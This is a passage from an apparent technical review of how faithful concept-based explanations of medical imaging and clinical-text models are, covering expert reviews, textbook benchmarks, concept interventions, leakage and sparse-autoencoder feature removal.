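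Rafferty and colleagues measure what they call graph faithfulness by comparing the learned strengths with the radiologist's table. This is plausibility as defined in this report, because the table records an expert's beliefs. Pairs that the radiologist marked as unrelated had a strength of exactly zero in XpertCausal, but only because the design requires it. The team judges the explanations by whether the top-ranked findings appear in the radiology report, which is also a comparison with a clinician's account. One radiologist defined both the findings and the table, and the team has not yet tested the model on outside data or had radiologists formally assess its explanations.

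As in any bottleneck model, it is unclear what the scores for the findings depend on. The network that scores "absent lung markings" learned from films and reports in which collapsed lungs and drains often appear together, so its score could depend on the drain. The formula would still correctly describe how a collapsed lung produces absent markings, and the table would still match the radiologist's knowledge. To test whether the score depends on the drain, someone would have to remove the drain from a film and run the network again.

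## Checking concepts against clinicians' judgement and textbook descriptions

Comparing XpertCausal's findings with radiology reports is one of many ways to check explanations against clinicians' knowledge. Other researchers ask clinicians what they think of an explanation, or compare it with the textbook description of the disease.

### How expert reviews work

A typical review asks a few specialists to score explanations. *HiGATE* explains a tissue classifier by highlighting cells and the regions around them. Five pathologists scored its explanations for 150 image patches on a scale of 1 to 5. The mean score for diagnostic relevance was 4.1, compared with 2.8, 2.6 and 2.1 for three other methods. None of the alternatives was deliberately wrong, so we don't know how the pathologists would have scored a well-presented false explanation.

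Other reviews use yes-or-no ratings. In *A multi-task and explainable swin transformer framework for cross-scale computational pathology*, three pathologists marked 100 heatmaps from a gastrointestinal cancer model as consistent or inconsistent with the structures they would have used themselves. They chose "consistent" about 86% of the time. The review was blind but included no fake heatmaps, so a rater who approved everything out of politeness would have looked much like one who had checked carefully.

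Some studies ask raters to order and describe a model's groups themselves. In *Artificial intelligence unravels interpretable malignancy grades of prostate cancer on histology images*, five senior pathologists received randomly labelled groups of prostate images that a model had sorted by risk. They ordered the groups by how closely the tissue resembled normal glands and explained the order in their own words. They did not know the patients' outcomes and could not confer. If pathologists can recover the model's order under these conditions, the groups differ in a way pathologists can see, and their explanations suggest what that difference might be.

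Fewer studies use decoys as a control. Gao, Yan and colleagues (2026) did so in *Morphology-based cytogenetic risk prediction in multiple myeloma from bone marrow smears*, which tests a model that predicts genetic risk in a bone marrow cancer from pictures of cells. Two blinded haematopathologists rated plausibility from 1 to 5, and the decoys were galleries of randomly sampled cells. If random cells score nearly as well as the cells the model selected, the ratings mostly reflect the raters' leniency.

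### Five gastroenterologists, five kinds of explanation

Storås, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection*, asked specialists about a neural network that sorts endoscopy images into normal and abnormal. The network was right on 95% of held-out images from its main training sources and on 88% of a second set drawn mostly from other datasets. The specialists saw five kinds of explanation:

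- GradCAM heatmaps, which show the regions that matter most to a prediction.
- Heatmaps from Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP), which do this separately for "polyp" and "instrument".
- TCAV scores for the same two concepts.
- Prototype maps, which group images that the network handles in similar ways and show a typical image for each group.
- Matrices of how much each learned concept matters to each group.

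Storås and colleagues picked the images by hand from a test set of 100 and sent out a nine-question questionnaire. Five gastroenterologists took part, all experienced endoscopists with some knowledge of machine learning. They answered in free text and gave no numerical ratings, so the verdicts below are the researchers' summaries.

| Explanation | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 | Doctor 3 | Doctor 4 | Doctor 5 |
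|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM heatmaps | Positive | Positive | Mixed | Negative | Positive |
| CRP heatmaps | Negative | Negative | Positive | Negative | Positive |
| TCAV scores | Positive | Positive | Negative | Negative | Positive |
| Prototype maps | Positive | Positive | Negative | For developers | Positive |
| Concept matrices | Positive | Positive | Negative | For developers | Positive |
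| Preferred | GradCAM | Matrices | GradCAM or CRP | None | GradCAM, CRP and TCAV together |

No explanation pleased all five doctors. Doctors 1 and 2 gave the same verdicts throughout but preferred different methods, while doctor 3 liked only the one kind of explanation that they both disliked. Several doctors thought the CRP heatmaps contained too much information for use during a procedure, and one thought the TCAV plot contained too little. The doctors agreed much more about what the typical images showed. Most were recognisable as particular findings, conditions or landmarks in the gut, and the doctors largely gave them the same names, although some complained that the images were too small.

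These opinions about explanations are a different kind of evidence from trials of clinicians making decisions. They are also flawed as a check on the explanations, as the results for instruments show.

TCAV gave "polyp" the maximum score for abnormal images and found "instrument" insignificant. Storås and colleagues write that the second result is medically unsurprising, because endoscopy instruments appear in images of both healthy and diseased patients. The doctors also thought the scores were as expected. But the CRP heatmaps suggested that the network associated instruments with normal images. To test this, Storås and colleagues cut instruments out of some images and pasted them into others. Accuracy fell from 0.943 to 0.783 on abnormal images and rose slightly, from 0.949 to 0.967, on normal images.

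Pasted tubes covering polyps could explain some of the fall, but not the rise on normal images. Both changes would be expected if instruments push the network towards "normal", so the more sensible-looking result was probably the wrong one. Three of the five doctors were positive about the TCAV scores and only two about the CRP heatmaps, which had shown the shortcut. The questionnaire asked what they thought of each explanation and which they preferred. It did not ask which was true, and they had no means of working that out.

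### When a language model names the features

*MedSAE* used MedGemma to name concepts, without involving clinicians. MedCLIP, a vision-language model for chest X-rays, produces 512 numbers for each film, and an autoencoder expands these into 8,192 features, about 30% of which are never active. For each feature, MedGemma received the 15 films with the highest activation and 15 from around the median. Its instructions were to name a shared concept in 5 to 10 words, ignore films that did not fit, and be "precise and creative".

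MedGemma was then used to test the names. Given a name and a set of films, half of which activated the feature, it had to pick out the films that matched. Guessing would be right half the time. The best name reached 82%, and 21 different names reached about 70% or more, compared with two for MedCLIP's original numbers. The autoencoder had sixteen times as many features, and so more chances of a high score, but it also did better when the researchers compared the whole distributions, which allows for this. Accuracy dropped when they shuffled the names among the features, so the names do contain some information about the films.

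The test is weaker than it sounds, as the invented drain model from the previous section shows. Suppose somebody names its only feature "pleural line", and a judge with perfect eyesight takes the test. Of the films that activate the feature, 80% show a line, and of those that don't, 95% show none. The judge scores

$$\frac{0.80 + 0.95}{2} = 87.5\%$$

which beats every name in *MedSAE*, and the name is wrong. "Chest drain" would have scored 100%, but nobody proposed it. One of *MedSAE*'s own labels is "Severe right-sided pneumothorax with significant subcutaneous emphysema and multiple lines/tubes in place". It scored 73%, and the test cannot tell whether the feature responds to the collapsed lung, to the air under the skin or to the tubes.

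The five-way test that Wesp and colleagues gave MedGemma is an improvement, but they drew the four wrong descriptions at random from those of other features. A description of a different body part is easy to rule out. Telling "pleural line" from "chest drain" is harder and more important.

*MedSAE* also correlates each feature with the findings recorded for the films in CheXpert, a large public dataset. On average, the autoencoder's features were slightly more specific to one finding than MedCLIP's numbers (an entropy of 2.25 against 2.38, where lower means more specific). But software extracted these findings from written reports, so they are not a clinician's reading of the film either. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), two radiologists read 120 films from CheXpert and a similar dataset, MIMIC-CXR, and each agreed with the recorded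 labels less than 60% of the time. Agreement was below 40% for pneumothorax, pneumonia and lung cancer on CheXpert. Some of the disagreement may come from findings the radiologists missed, since a small pneumothorax is hard to see on a frontal film.

Labels from language models are not much more reliable. In *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease* (2026), most of the radiologists reviewing a film disagreed with the suggested labels in 619 of 1,000 cases. Those labels described whole films, and nobody has done the same count for autoencoder features, but the result is a reason to keep the human check. *MedSAE* itself lists validation by medical experts as still necessary.

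Clinicians can also supply the names themselves. Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis (2026), in *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading*, started from an autoencoder with 2,048 features for prostate tissue. They used 812 tissue samples on which three pathologists had each outlined structures such as cribriform glands (glands with sieve-like holes). They trained the autoencoder further so that a small set of features would predict the fraction of pathologists who had marked each spot. This gave names to 69 features in six groups and left 1,979 unnamed.

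These names come from pathologists' drawings, including where the pathologists disagreed, and not from a language model. The names still depend on which structures occur together. Comedonecrosis (dead tissue in the middle of a gland) and solid tumour groups share most of their features with a third structure, cords of tumour cells, because the three tend to appear together in the drawings. The extra training also pushed the features towards the pathologists' vocabulary, so a good match is partly a result of the design.

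### Comparing explanations with textbook descriptions

*Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers* (Lazard, Bouzid and colleagues, 2026) turns the comparison with textbooks into a benchmark called MorphoRecoveryBench. Its seven tasks cover six organs, and each task involves telling apart two classes of microscope slide. Five tasks distinguish subtypes of cancer, such as adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma of the lung, and two distinguish molecular types of breast and bowel cancer. Pathologists already know what these classes look like, in some cases because the class is defined by its appearance.

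Eleven of the 14 classes have a reference text. The other three have no typical look beyond lacking the features of their opposite. To write the texts, the team collected features from the literature, preferably from the World Health Organization's classification of tumours, and a pathologist removed the vague ones and condensed the rest into one to three sentences. The reference for squamous cell carcinoma of the lung, for example, lists keratinisation, squamous pearls and bridges between cells.

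The explanations draw on a bank of 989 terms, which Lazard and colleagues mined from the captions of educational pathology videos. A language model removed diagnoses such as "carcinoma" but kept terms such as "signet ring cell", so that an explanation could not simply name the class.

Their own method, SCOPE, works on a classifier that cuts a slide into tiles, turns each tile into a vector and averages the vectors, giving more weight to the tiles it attends to. SCOPE then uses SpLiCE to rewrite the averaged vector as a sum of about 25 terms. Because the last step of the classifier is linear, its log-odds split up exactly:

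$$\ell = \sum_{k} u_k\,(\tilde{c}_k^{\top} w) + \rho + b$$

Here $u_k$ is the amount of term $k$ in the slide, $\tilde{c}_k$ is the vector for that term, $w$ and $b$ are the classifier's weights and offset, and $\rho$ is whatever the terms do not capture. SCOPE averages each term's contribution over all slides, and the language model GPT-5.2 describes the result in one to three sentences.

GPT-5.2 also acts as the judge. It splits the explanation into claims and the reference into features, and matches them up. Precision $P$ is the share of claims that match the reference, recall $R$ is the share of reference features that the explanation mentions, and

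$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

In one run, the explanation for clear-cell kidney cancer included everything in the reference ($R = 1$), but only 43% of its claims matched it, so $F_1$ was 0.60.

Lazard and colleagues compared SCOPE with two methods that assign terms to each tile separately. The dense method scores a tile by its similarity to all 989 terms, and the sparse method applies SpLiCE to every tile. They also ran random terms through the same writing and judging steps. The AUROC in the table is the probability that the classifier ranks a slide of one class above a slide of the other, so guessing would give 0.5.

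| Method | Classifier's AUROC | Explanation's mean $F_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Random terms | – | 0.09 |
| Dense, per tile | 0.88 | 0.11 |
| Sparse, per tile | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| SCOPE (sparse, whole slide) | 0.95 | 0.50 |

The dense explanations were statistically indistinguishable from random ones, even though the underlying classifier worked well. Keeping only the 25 most similar terms per tile raised the score to 0.31.

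A side experiment on kidney tissue suggests why. For each of 200 concepts, the team took images with and without it and checked which terms in the bank had scores that separated the two sets. With dense scores, an average of 83 terms did. Images with clear cytoplasm also scored highly for "corps ronds", a kind of abnormal skin cell. A classifier can use any of these terms, and the right one is usually hard to pick out among them. SpLiCE cut the average to 1.9 terms, but it was worse at recognising the right concept, with the mean AUROC falling from 0.73 to 0.58. The explanations therefore improved because there were fewer irrelevant terms, despite the weaker recognition.

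Scores varied considerably around the average, depending on the cancer type. SCOPE scored 0.69 for clear-cell kidney cancer and 0.32 for the papillary and chromophobe types. Random terms scored 0.23 for basal-like breast cancer but only 0.02 for lobular breast cancer, probably because the reference for basal-like cancer is a long list of features found in many aggressive tumours. A score of 0.25 is therefore well above the random baseline for lobular cancer but barely above it for basal-like cancer. Scores also varied by chance when the team repeated only the writing and judging steps on the same lists of terms, about as much as they did between separately trained classifiers.

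#### The judge and the pathologist

To check the automated judge, a pathologist graded 47 of the explanations by the same rules. The two sets of $F_1$ scores were closely correlated (Pearson 0.87, Spearman 0.85). But for the 11 explanations from SCOPE, the pathologist's mean was 0.437 and the judge's was 0.516. The judge's prompt includes an instruction to "be generous" with equivalent terms, which may account for some of the gap. The 47 also include many dense explanations that both graders scored close to zero, and obviously bad items like these make a high correlation easier to get. The judge seems good enough to rank methods, but not to give reliable absolute scores. With only one pathologist, the check also can't measure how much pathologists would differ from each other.

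The pathologist who reviewed the errors found two main kinds. The most common was confabulation, where an explanation includes a feature that does not belong in the organ. For example, the explanation for clear-cell kidney cancer included sebaceous differentiation and mild acanthosis, which describe skin. Some of these errors come from the vision-language model, which gives "clear nucleus" and "corps ronds" almost the same vector.

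The other was that references are general while the explanations are very specific, so an explanation can be true and still match nothing in the reference. The choice of vocabulary can have a large effect on agreement. *Transparent and Clinically Interpretable AI for Lung Cancer Detection in Chest X-Rays* (Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan, 2024), an earlier project by the XpertCausal team, began with 28 concepts that a radiologist had picked from 100 reports. The top-ranked concept captured the reported ones 27.3% of the time, which rose to 97.1% after a radiologist merged the 28 concepts into six groups. Rafferty and colleagues attribute the increase to fewer duplicates and more examples per group. It is also easier to be right with six options, especially when half the films are healthy and one of the groups is "unremarkable".

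#### Good classifiers with bad explanations

The scores for SCOPE's explanations varied with the backbone, the vision-language model that turns tiles and terms into vectors. Classifiers built on three different backbones all had an AUROC above 0.86, but the explanations scored 0.50 with PathGen-CLIP-L, 0.27 with MUSK and 0.22 with CONCH.

The low scores for the classifiers built on MUSK and CONCH can be read in two ways. These classifiers may use much the same tissue features as the PathGen-CLIP-L classifier, but SCOPE may translate them into the wrong words because MUSK and CONCH match words to images less precisely. Lazard and colleagues lean toward this reading, and suspect that PathGen-CLIP-L benefits from training captions that describe tissue in more detail. Alternatively, the classifiers may rely on different features, in which case an explanation could be accurate and still score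 low. Testing more slides would not show which reading is right, because the score would be the same under both.

### How far clinicians agree with one another

An explanation can only match "the experts" as well as the experts match each other. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which two raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two raters each approve 90% of explanations and agree on 86% of them. They would agree on $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 82\%$ by chance, so kappa is only $0.04/0.18 = 0.22$. Fleiss' kappa extends this to more than two raters.

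Kappa measures agreement between two sets of ratings, so its meaning depends on who gave them. The gastrointestinal study with 100 heatmaps reports a kappa of 0.79 between the experts and the model, but a heatmap is not a rating. If every heatmap were counted as a rating of "consistent", kappa would be exactly 0 whatever the experts answered, so the reported figure must measure something else.

Clinicians agree much more on some concepts than on others. *Finding Holes* compared nine pathologists on whether 88 prostate slides showed the cribriform pattern. Each pathologist's average kappa with the others was between 0.35 and 0.62. With that much disagreement about whether the pattern is present, one pathologist's judgement is weak evidence for or against a feature called "cribriform".

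*CheXthought* (2026) used 22,712 chest X-rays, each with at least two independent readings. Agreement between readers (kappa) was 0.70 for fractures and 0.60 for lung lesions. Fractures are rare but look distinctive, and disagreement seems to come mainly from vague definitions rather than rarity. Agreement was also higher among more experienced readers, with a kappa of about 0.50 among residents in their second year after medical school and 0.74 among staff radiologists.

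Raters' prior knowledge of a case can also raise agreement. For *Pathologist-like explainable AI for interpretable Gleason grading in prostate cancer*, Mittmann, Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues (2025) recruited 54 pathologists from ten countries, most of them to mark structures in 1,015 prostate samples using an agreed list of terms. Three pathologists marked each sample. Their agreement on Gleason patterns, the classes of tissue architecture that make up the standard grade for prostate cancer, ranged from a kappa of 0.23 to 1.00 across the groups of three. The pathologists could see the Gleason score that colleagues had already given the sample. They were free to disagree with it, but some of their agreement may come from having seen the same score.

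Mittmann and colleagues kept the pathologists' disagreement in their training labels. If two of three pathologists marked a region as one structure, the training target for that structure was two thirds. A benchmark of explanations could treat its references the same way, giving partial credit for a feature that only some experts would list.

### What agreement establishes

Checks against experts and textbooks work well for rejecting bad explanations. The dense explanations in MorphoRecoveryBench were no better than random terms, and finding this out didn't require examining the classifier's internals. An explanation of kidney cancer that mentions acanthosis contains at least one wrong term.

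A concept name that doesn't fit the tissue doesn't necessarily make the rest of the explanation wrong. The dense method feeds its concept scores into a linear classifier, so each score's contribution to that classifier's output is exact. The explanation therefore correctly shows which scores mattered, even if they are misnamed.

Agreement is much weaker evidence that a model uses a concept. SCOPE can explain the same classifier with more or fewer terms, and the mean $F_1$ was 0.34 with two terms per slide, 0.48 with 25 and 0.36 with 150. Adding words from the reference texts that were missing from the bank raised the score for one type of liver cancer from 0.50 to 0.72 but lowered it for one type of bowel cancer from 0.43 to 0.33. The classifier did not change in any of these runs. The higher-scoring explanations may also describe it more accurately, but their scores are not evidence that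 they do.

The check also penalises true explanations of bad models, as Lago and colleagues pointed out with their classifier that uses the background of the image. Suppose a hospital marks its squamous carcinomas with blue ink and a classifier learns to detect the ink. The explanation "blue ink at the edge of the slide" would be entirely correct but have an $F_1$ of 0, while a false explanation that lists keratin, pearls and bridges between cells would score 1. SCOPE could not produce the true explanation, because its bank is meant to contain only terms for what tissue looks like.

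A correct new finding would also look like an error when checked against a current reference text. Lazard and colleagues also applied SCOPE to 26 molecular tasks and obtained 34 descriptions. For most of these tasks, nobody knows what the tissue should look like, so there is no textbook to check the descriptions against. The researchers call the descriptions hypotheses and suggest that experts grade the proposed features on new patients to see whether the features are associated with the class.

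Review is still necessary because a feature has no clinical name until someone gives it one, and an investigator can only edit out a cue that someone has thought of. Storås and colleagues tested instruments because they knew that an instrument is not evidence of a healthy gut. Their prototype maps also showed that the network used a green inset picture, which shows the position of the endoscope, as a cue for normal images. The gastroenterologists noticed that polyps stained with blue dye formed a separate group. One of them recognised a familiar fault, in which software mistakes a polyp for a new one when its appearance changes during a procedure. Reviewers who look for odd features as well as reassuring ones can find things that no score against a textbook would reveal.

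### A stronger design

Most of the parts of a better review already exist in separate studies. Put together, it could go like this:

1. Recruit at least three clinicians who work independently, and don't tell them the diagnosis, the model's output or the method behind each explanation.
2. Show them the images that activate a feature most, next to images that don't activate it, and ask for everything the first set has in common. Only then show them a proposed name.
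3. Mix in decoys. Some should be random, such as a gallery of unrelated images under a sensible name. Others should be mislabelled with something close, so that a gallery of effusions carries the name of a different shadow at the base of the lung. Include likely shortcuts among the names.
4. Ask separately whether the named thing is visible and whether it is a good reason for the diagnosis.
5. Decide on the measure beforehand. Report kappa between the raters for each concept, and the approval rate for genuine explanations minus the rate for decoys.

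The subtraction in step 5 can change the conclusion. Suppose raters approve 86% of genuine explanations. If they approve only 20% of decoys, they can tell the two apart, but if they approve 80% of decoys, they are approving most explanations of either kind. Readers couldn't distinguish these cases if a paper reported only the 86%.

Step 4 keeps an explanation that faithfully reports a shortcut from just getting a low score. Clinicians would rate a drain as clearly visible but a bad reason for the prediction, and a developer would want to know about that combination first.

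Step 2 would have helped in the invented example of the drain model. If the investigators had asked the radiologist what the 200 most active films had in common before showing any name, the radiologist would have had a good chance of noticing a chest drain on every one. The investigators would then have known what to erase.

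## Removing a concept inside the model

Researchers can test whether a model relies on a concept by erasing it from the X-ray, as with the chest drain, or by erasing it partway through the model's computation. The second method requires no image editing, so researchers can use it for thousands of patients, and it also works on clinical notes and ECGs. However, it is hard to know what the edit has removed.

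### Overwriting a concept score

In a concept bottleneck model, the diagnosis depends only on the concept scores, so the procedure is short:

1. Run the image through $g$ to get the scores.
2. Replace one score and leave the others as they are.
3. Run $f$ on the edited scores and compare the new output with the old one.

Suppose an invented melanoma model scores a lesion from 0 to 1 for an atypical pigment network ($n$) and for streaks ($s$), and computes

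$$\text{log-odds} = 3n + 2s - 2$$

A lesion with $n = 0.9$ and $s = 0.8$ gets log-odds of 2.3, or a probability of 0.91. A dermatologist sees that the "streaks" are hairs and sets $s$ to 0. The log-odds fall to 0.7 and the probability to 0.67.

In *CoPA*, Dong, Lin and Yang (2025) ran this test on a model that applies a seven-point checklist for melanoma. Each item has several possible values, such as a typical or an atypical pigment network, and the model divides its confidence among them. To correct an item the model had got wrong, they set the confidence in the true value to 1. To corrupt an item it had got right, they set the confidence in the true value to 0 and rescaled the rest.

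| Edit | Accuracy of the diagnosis |
|---|---|
| None | 86.0% |
| One concept corrected | 86.5% |
| Two concepts corrected | 87.1% |
| One concept corrupted | 83.6% |
| Two concepts corrupted | 82.8% |

The changes go in the expected directions but are small. The test set is 15% of 827 images, or about 124, so each image accounts for about 0.8 points. Averaged over three random seeds, correcting one concept raised the number of correctly classified images by less than one, and corrupting two concepts lowered it by about four.

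Correcting up to two concepts per image reduced the share of wrong diagnoses only from 14.0% to 12.9%. This gain is surprisingly small. The model identified 77.1% of concepts correctly, so it got about 1.6 of the seven wrong per image, and the corrections should have removed a large share of these errors. Most of the misdiagnoses must have had some other source, such as further wrong concepts or the way the model combines them.

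Dong and colleagues conclude that the model relies heavily on its concepts and that its explanations are faithful. But the test succeeds partly because of how the model is built. The concept scores are the only input to the diagnosis, so changing them must change some diagnoses unless the model ignores them. In the invented melanoma model, the formula alone shows that setting $s$ to 0 lowers the log-odds by $2s$. The test is still useful for measuring how much each score matters across real patients, especially when $f$ is more complicated than a weighted sum.

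Overwriting a score does not test whether the score tracks the finding it is named after. If the "streaks" score had always responded to hairs, overwriting it would have had the same effect. Such a mismatch is a real risk when the concept labels come from radiology reports, as they do for XpertCausal and for XpertXAI, the chest X-ray model in *Explainability Through Human-Centric Design for XAI in Lung Cancer Detection* (Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan, 2025).

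### Removing many concepts at once

Some studies pair an intervention with a review by clinicians. *Learning Label-Efficient Interpretable Medical Image Diagnosis via Semi-supervised Hypergraph Concept Bottleneck Model* (Yang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) did this for placenta accreta spectrum, a condition in which the placenta grows too deeply into the womb and can cause severe bleeding. Its model, HyperCBM, grades ultrasound scans into three levels of severity using 45 concepts, such as lacunae (blood-filled spaces in the placenta). The model links related concepts in a hypergraph, a network in which one link can join more than two items.

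Two radiologists independently examined heatmaps for individual concepts and agreed that the highlighted regions matched the intended findings. To test faithfulness, Yang and colleagues then chose a threshold and set every concept score above it to zero. Lower thresholds remove more concepts:

| Threshold | AUC for severity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (nothing removed) | 86.7% | 72.9% |
| 0.8 | 84.1% | 71.3% |
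| 0.1 | 70.2% | 56.4% |

The radiologists who reviewed the heatmaps judged where the model locates each concept, while the removal test shows that the high-scoring concepts together affect the grade. Neither shows that lacunae in particular affect it, because the test removed them along with everything else above the threshold. Yang and colleagues also show that correcting the score for a single concept, skin thickening, changed a diagnosis from benign to malignant, but they show this on only one patient's breast scan.

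There is also no comparison with removing the same number of randomly chosen concepts. Setting dozens of scores to zero would probably harm any model whose training data included no patients with such scores, whichever concepts were removed.

### How label information leaks into concept scores

At the lowest threshold, HyperCBM had no concept score above 0.1 to work with, but it still ranked severity much better than chance. One likely reason is the way it represents concepts. Like some other recent bottleneck models, it gives each concept two vectors, one for "present" and one for "absent", and mixes them according to the concept's score $q$:

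$$v = q\,v_{\text{present}} + (1 - q)\,v_{\text{absent}}$$

Setting $q$ to zero leaves the "absent" vector, which the network also computes from the image. This vector can differ between two patients who both lack the finding, and it could carry information about severity. The bottleneck can therefore pass more information than the 45 scores contain.

Researchers call this leakage, meaning that information about the label reaches the output through a concept's channel although it is not information about the concept. Another result from Yang and colleagues also suggests leakage. When only 1% of the training scans had concept labels, the average AUC for recognising concepts was 52.7%, barely better than guessing, but the AUC for severity was 76.2%. Unless the model recognised a few concepts well despite the low average, it was grading severity from something other than the concepts it named.

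Leakage does not require vectors, because a single score has room for it too. Take another invented melanoma model, and consider only lesions without streaks. The model gives melanomas a streaks score of 0.2 and harmless moles a score of 0.1, then computes

$$\text{log-odds} = 40\,(s - 0.15)$$

which gives a probability of 0.88 for the melanomas and 0.12 for the moles. Anyone who counts scores below 0.5 as "absent" will find that the model recognises streaks perfectly. Now set the score to zero. The log-odds fall to −6 for every lesion, and the model misses every melanoma. The result looks like strong evidence that the model depends on streaks, although none of the lesions had any.

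Joint training encourages this. CoPA, for example, minimises

$$\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{concept}} + (1 - \lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{diagnosis}}$$

with $\lambda = 0.5$, so the diagnosis influences the concept scores throughout training. A small shift in a score costs little in concept accuracy and may improve the diagnosis.

Replacing concept scores with their true values helps expose leakage. In the invented example the true value is 0, and substituting it ruins the diagnoses, which should not happen if the model uses streaks as a dermatologist would. Something similar happened in the jointly trained knee model that Koh and colleagues studied, where the radiologists' true values made the grades slightly worse. In CoPA the corrections helped, which is somewhat reassuring, but Dong and colleagues corrected only one or two wrong concepts and left the other scores unrounded. Replacing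 all seven scores with true values would be a harder test.

If $f$ is trained separately, on the clinicians' own concept values, it cannot learn to use extra information encoded in the decimals of the predicted scores. Those scores can still track the wrong finding, but $f$ has learned to treat each one as a measure of the finding it is named after.

### Subtracting a feature from the activations

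Most models have no concept scores to overwrite. With a sparse autoencoder, one can instead remove a learned feature from the activations of an existing model:

1. Run the input through the model up to some layer and record the activations $h$.
2. Run $h$ through the autoencoder and read off the activation $z_j$ of the feature in question.
3. Subtract that feature's contribution, which is its activation times its decoder direction $d_j$:

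$$\tilde{h} = h - z_j\,d_j$$

4. Run the rest of the model on $\tilde{h}$ and compare the outputs.

For text, the model has one list of activations per token (a word or part of a word), and the subtraction applies to each list.

Subtracting the feature from $h$ avoids adding the autoencoder's reconstruction error, which would also change the output if we simply set $z_j$ to zero and passed on the reconstruction. Suppose $h = (5, 3)$ and the autoencoder rebuilds it as $(4, 3)$, with an "effusion" feature of activation 4 along the direction $(1, 0)$. Subtracting the feature from $h$ gives $(1, 3)$, which keeps the 1 that the autoencoder missed. If the missed part also encodes information about the effusion, the removal is incomplete and the test understates the concept's effect.

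An early medical use was in automated medical coding, which assigns billing and diagnosis codes to clinical notes. The usual explanations highlight the words that a model attends to, but these words can look unrelated to the code. In *Beyond Label Attention*, Wu, Wu and Sun (2024) reported that the highlighted word for a postoperative wound infection code could be "and". When they decomposed the activations at that word, they found a feature related to wounds failing to heal. The model had apparently stored information from the surrounding sentence at the position of "and".

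Wu and colleagues subtracted features and recomputed the probabilities of all the codes. Removing a "depression" feature, they reasoned, should affect the codes for depressive disorders and leave wound infection alone. They therefore looked at the ratio

$$\frac{\text{drop in the most likely code}}{\text{sum of absolute changes in all other codes}}$$

The method did better on this ratio than the alternatives, including removing whole tokens. The denominator matters because an edit that damages the whole model would also lower the score of the most likely code.

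### Suppressing artefacts in discharge notes

In *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, Mu and Chen (2026) tried to improve a model by subtraction. They used discharge notes from MIMIC-IV, a large database from a Boston hospital, to predict which intensive-care patients would die within 30 days of discharge. About 1,830 of the 49,832 notes belonged to patients who died. The notes contain separators, section headings and placeholders for deleted names, which a model can learn to use as shortcuts.

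The CAST method trains an autoencoder with 8,192 features on a language model's activations. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite labels each feature three times, based on the ten passages that activate it most. CAST suppresses a feature only if Gemini labels it all three times as an artefact of formatting or de-identification, unrelated to mortality. About half of the features labelled as artefacts at least once met this criterion. The labels agreed fairly well across the three runs, but they all came from Gemini, so the agreement is evidence of consistency, not accuracy.

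CAST subtracts all the suppressed features at once and then trains the later layers on what remains. The table compares it with ordinary training and with deleting the visible artefacts from the notes. TopK and Matryoshka are two autoencoder designs, and the scores are AUROCs.

| Language model and layer | Ordinary training | Artefacts deleted from text | CAST, TopK | CAST, Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
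| ClinicalBERT, 8 | 0.825 | 0.823 | 0.843 | 0.842 |
| ClinicalBERT, 11 | 0.832 | 0.855 | 0.858 | 0.838 |
| Clinical-Longformer, 8 | 0.856 | 0.837 | 0.852 | 0.853 |
| Clinical-Longformer, 11 | 0.867 | 0.857 | 0.874 | 0.864 |

CAST beat ordinary training in five of the eight comparisons, four of them by a statistically significant margin, and did slightly worse in three. The F1 score improved significantly in five comparisons when the cut-off for predicting death was fixed at 0.5, but in none when Mu and Chen tuned the cut-off for each model. The clearest gain was in the predicted probabilities, which were closer to the actual outcomes in seven of the eight comparisons. All the runs used one random seed, so some of the differences may be due to chance in training. For ClinicalBERT at layer 11, deleting the artefacts from the text worked nearly as well as the best version of CAST.

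Because CAST retrains the later layers, these results show how well a model can do without the suppressed features. To measure how much the ordinarily trained model relied on those features, one would instead have to subtract them from that model and recompute its predictions without further training.

#### A quick estimate of removal

For individual predictions, Mu and Chen do estimate what each remaining feature contributes. Doing this exactly takes a separate run of the later layers for every feature, so they use a shortcut based on the slope of the output:

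$$A_j(x) = \sum_t z_{t,j}\,\langle \nabla_t s(x),\, d_j \rangle$$

Here $s(x)$ is the log-odds of death, $\nabla_t s(x)$ is the gradient of $s(x)$ with respect to the activations at token $t$, and $z_{t,j}$ is how active the feature is at that token. TCAV also uses the slope along a direction, but it doesn't account for how strongly the concept is present. The shortcut takes one forward and one backward pass per batch, and the whole test set took about six minutes.

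To check the shortcut, they computed the exact effects for about 180 features in each of 30 notes. The average rank correlation was 0.976, so the shortcut ranks the features almost correctly. Its estimates of the effect sizes are less reliable, with a mean relative error of 0.38. An effect of 0.10 might typically come out as 0.06 or 0.14. The shortcut is good enough for choosing which features an expert should look at first, but too rough for telling a clinician how much a finding contributed.

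The check compares the shortcut with exact subtraction, so it cannot detect problems both share, such as a mislabeled feature.

### When other concepts change too

Measuring a concept's causal effect requires changing that concept alone, but subtracting a feature often changes other concepts too. The feature may cover several findings, like the merged feature for effusion and an enlarged heart, so that removing it removes both. Or two features may point in similar directions. Suppose a model reads effusion along $(1, 0)$ and an enlarged heart along $(0.6, 0.8)$. Subtracting an effusion of strength 1 lowers the reading for effusion by 1, but it also lowers the reading for an enlarged heart by 0.6.

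Duan and Qiu (2026), in *ECG-InterpBench*, measured side effects of this kind in models of electrocardiograms (ECGs), the electrical tracings of the heartbeat. The benchmark covers 49 concepts, such as heart rate and the duration of parts of the beat. For each concept, Duan and Qiu picked the five most relevant autoencoder features and moved them towards their average values on ECGs where the concept is high. For comparison, they did the same with five of the model's original activations. They adjusted both edits to shift the reading of the target concept by the same amount, at most a quarter of a standard deviation, and then looked at concepts from other families. The side-effect index is

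$$\frac{\text{typical change in other families' concepts}}{\text{change in the target concept}}$$

| ECG model | Concepts tested | Index, original activations | Index, autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARDIAC-FM | 5 | 1.61 | 0.97 |
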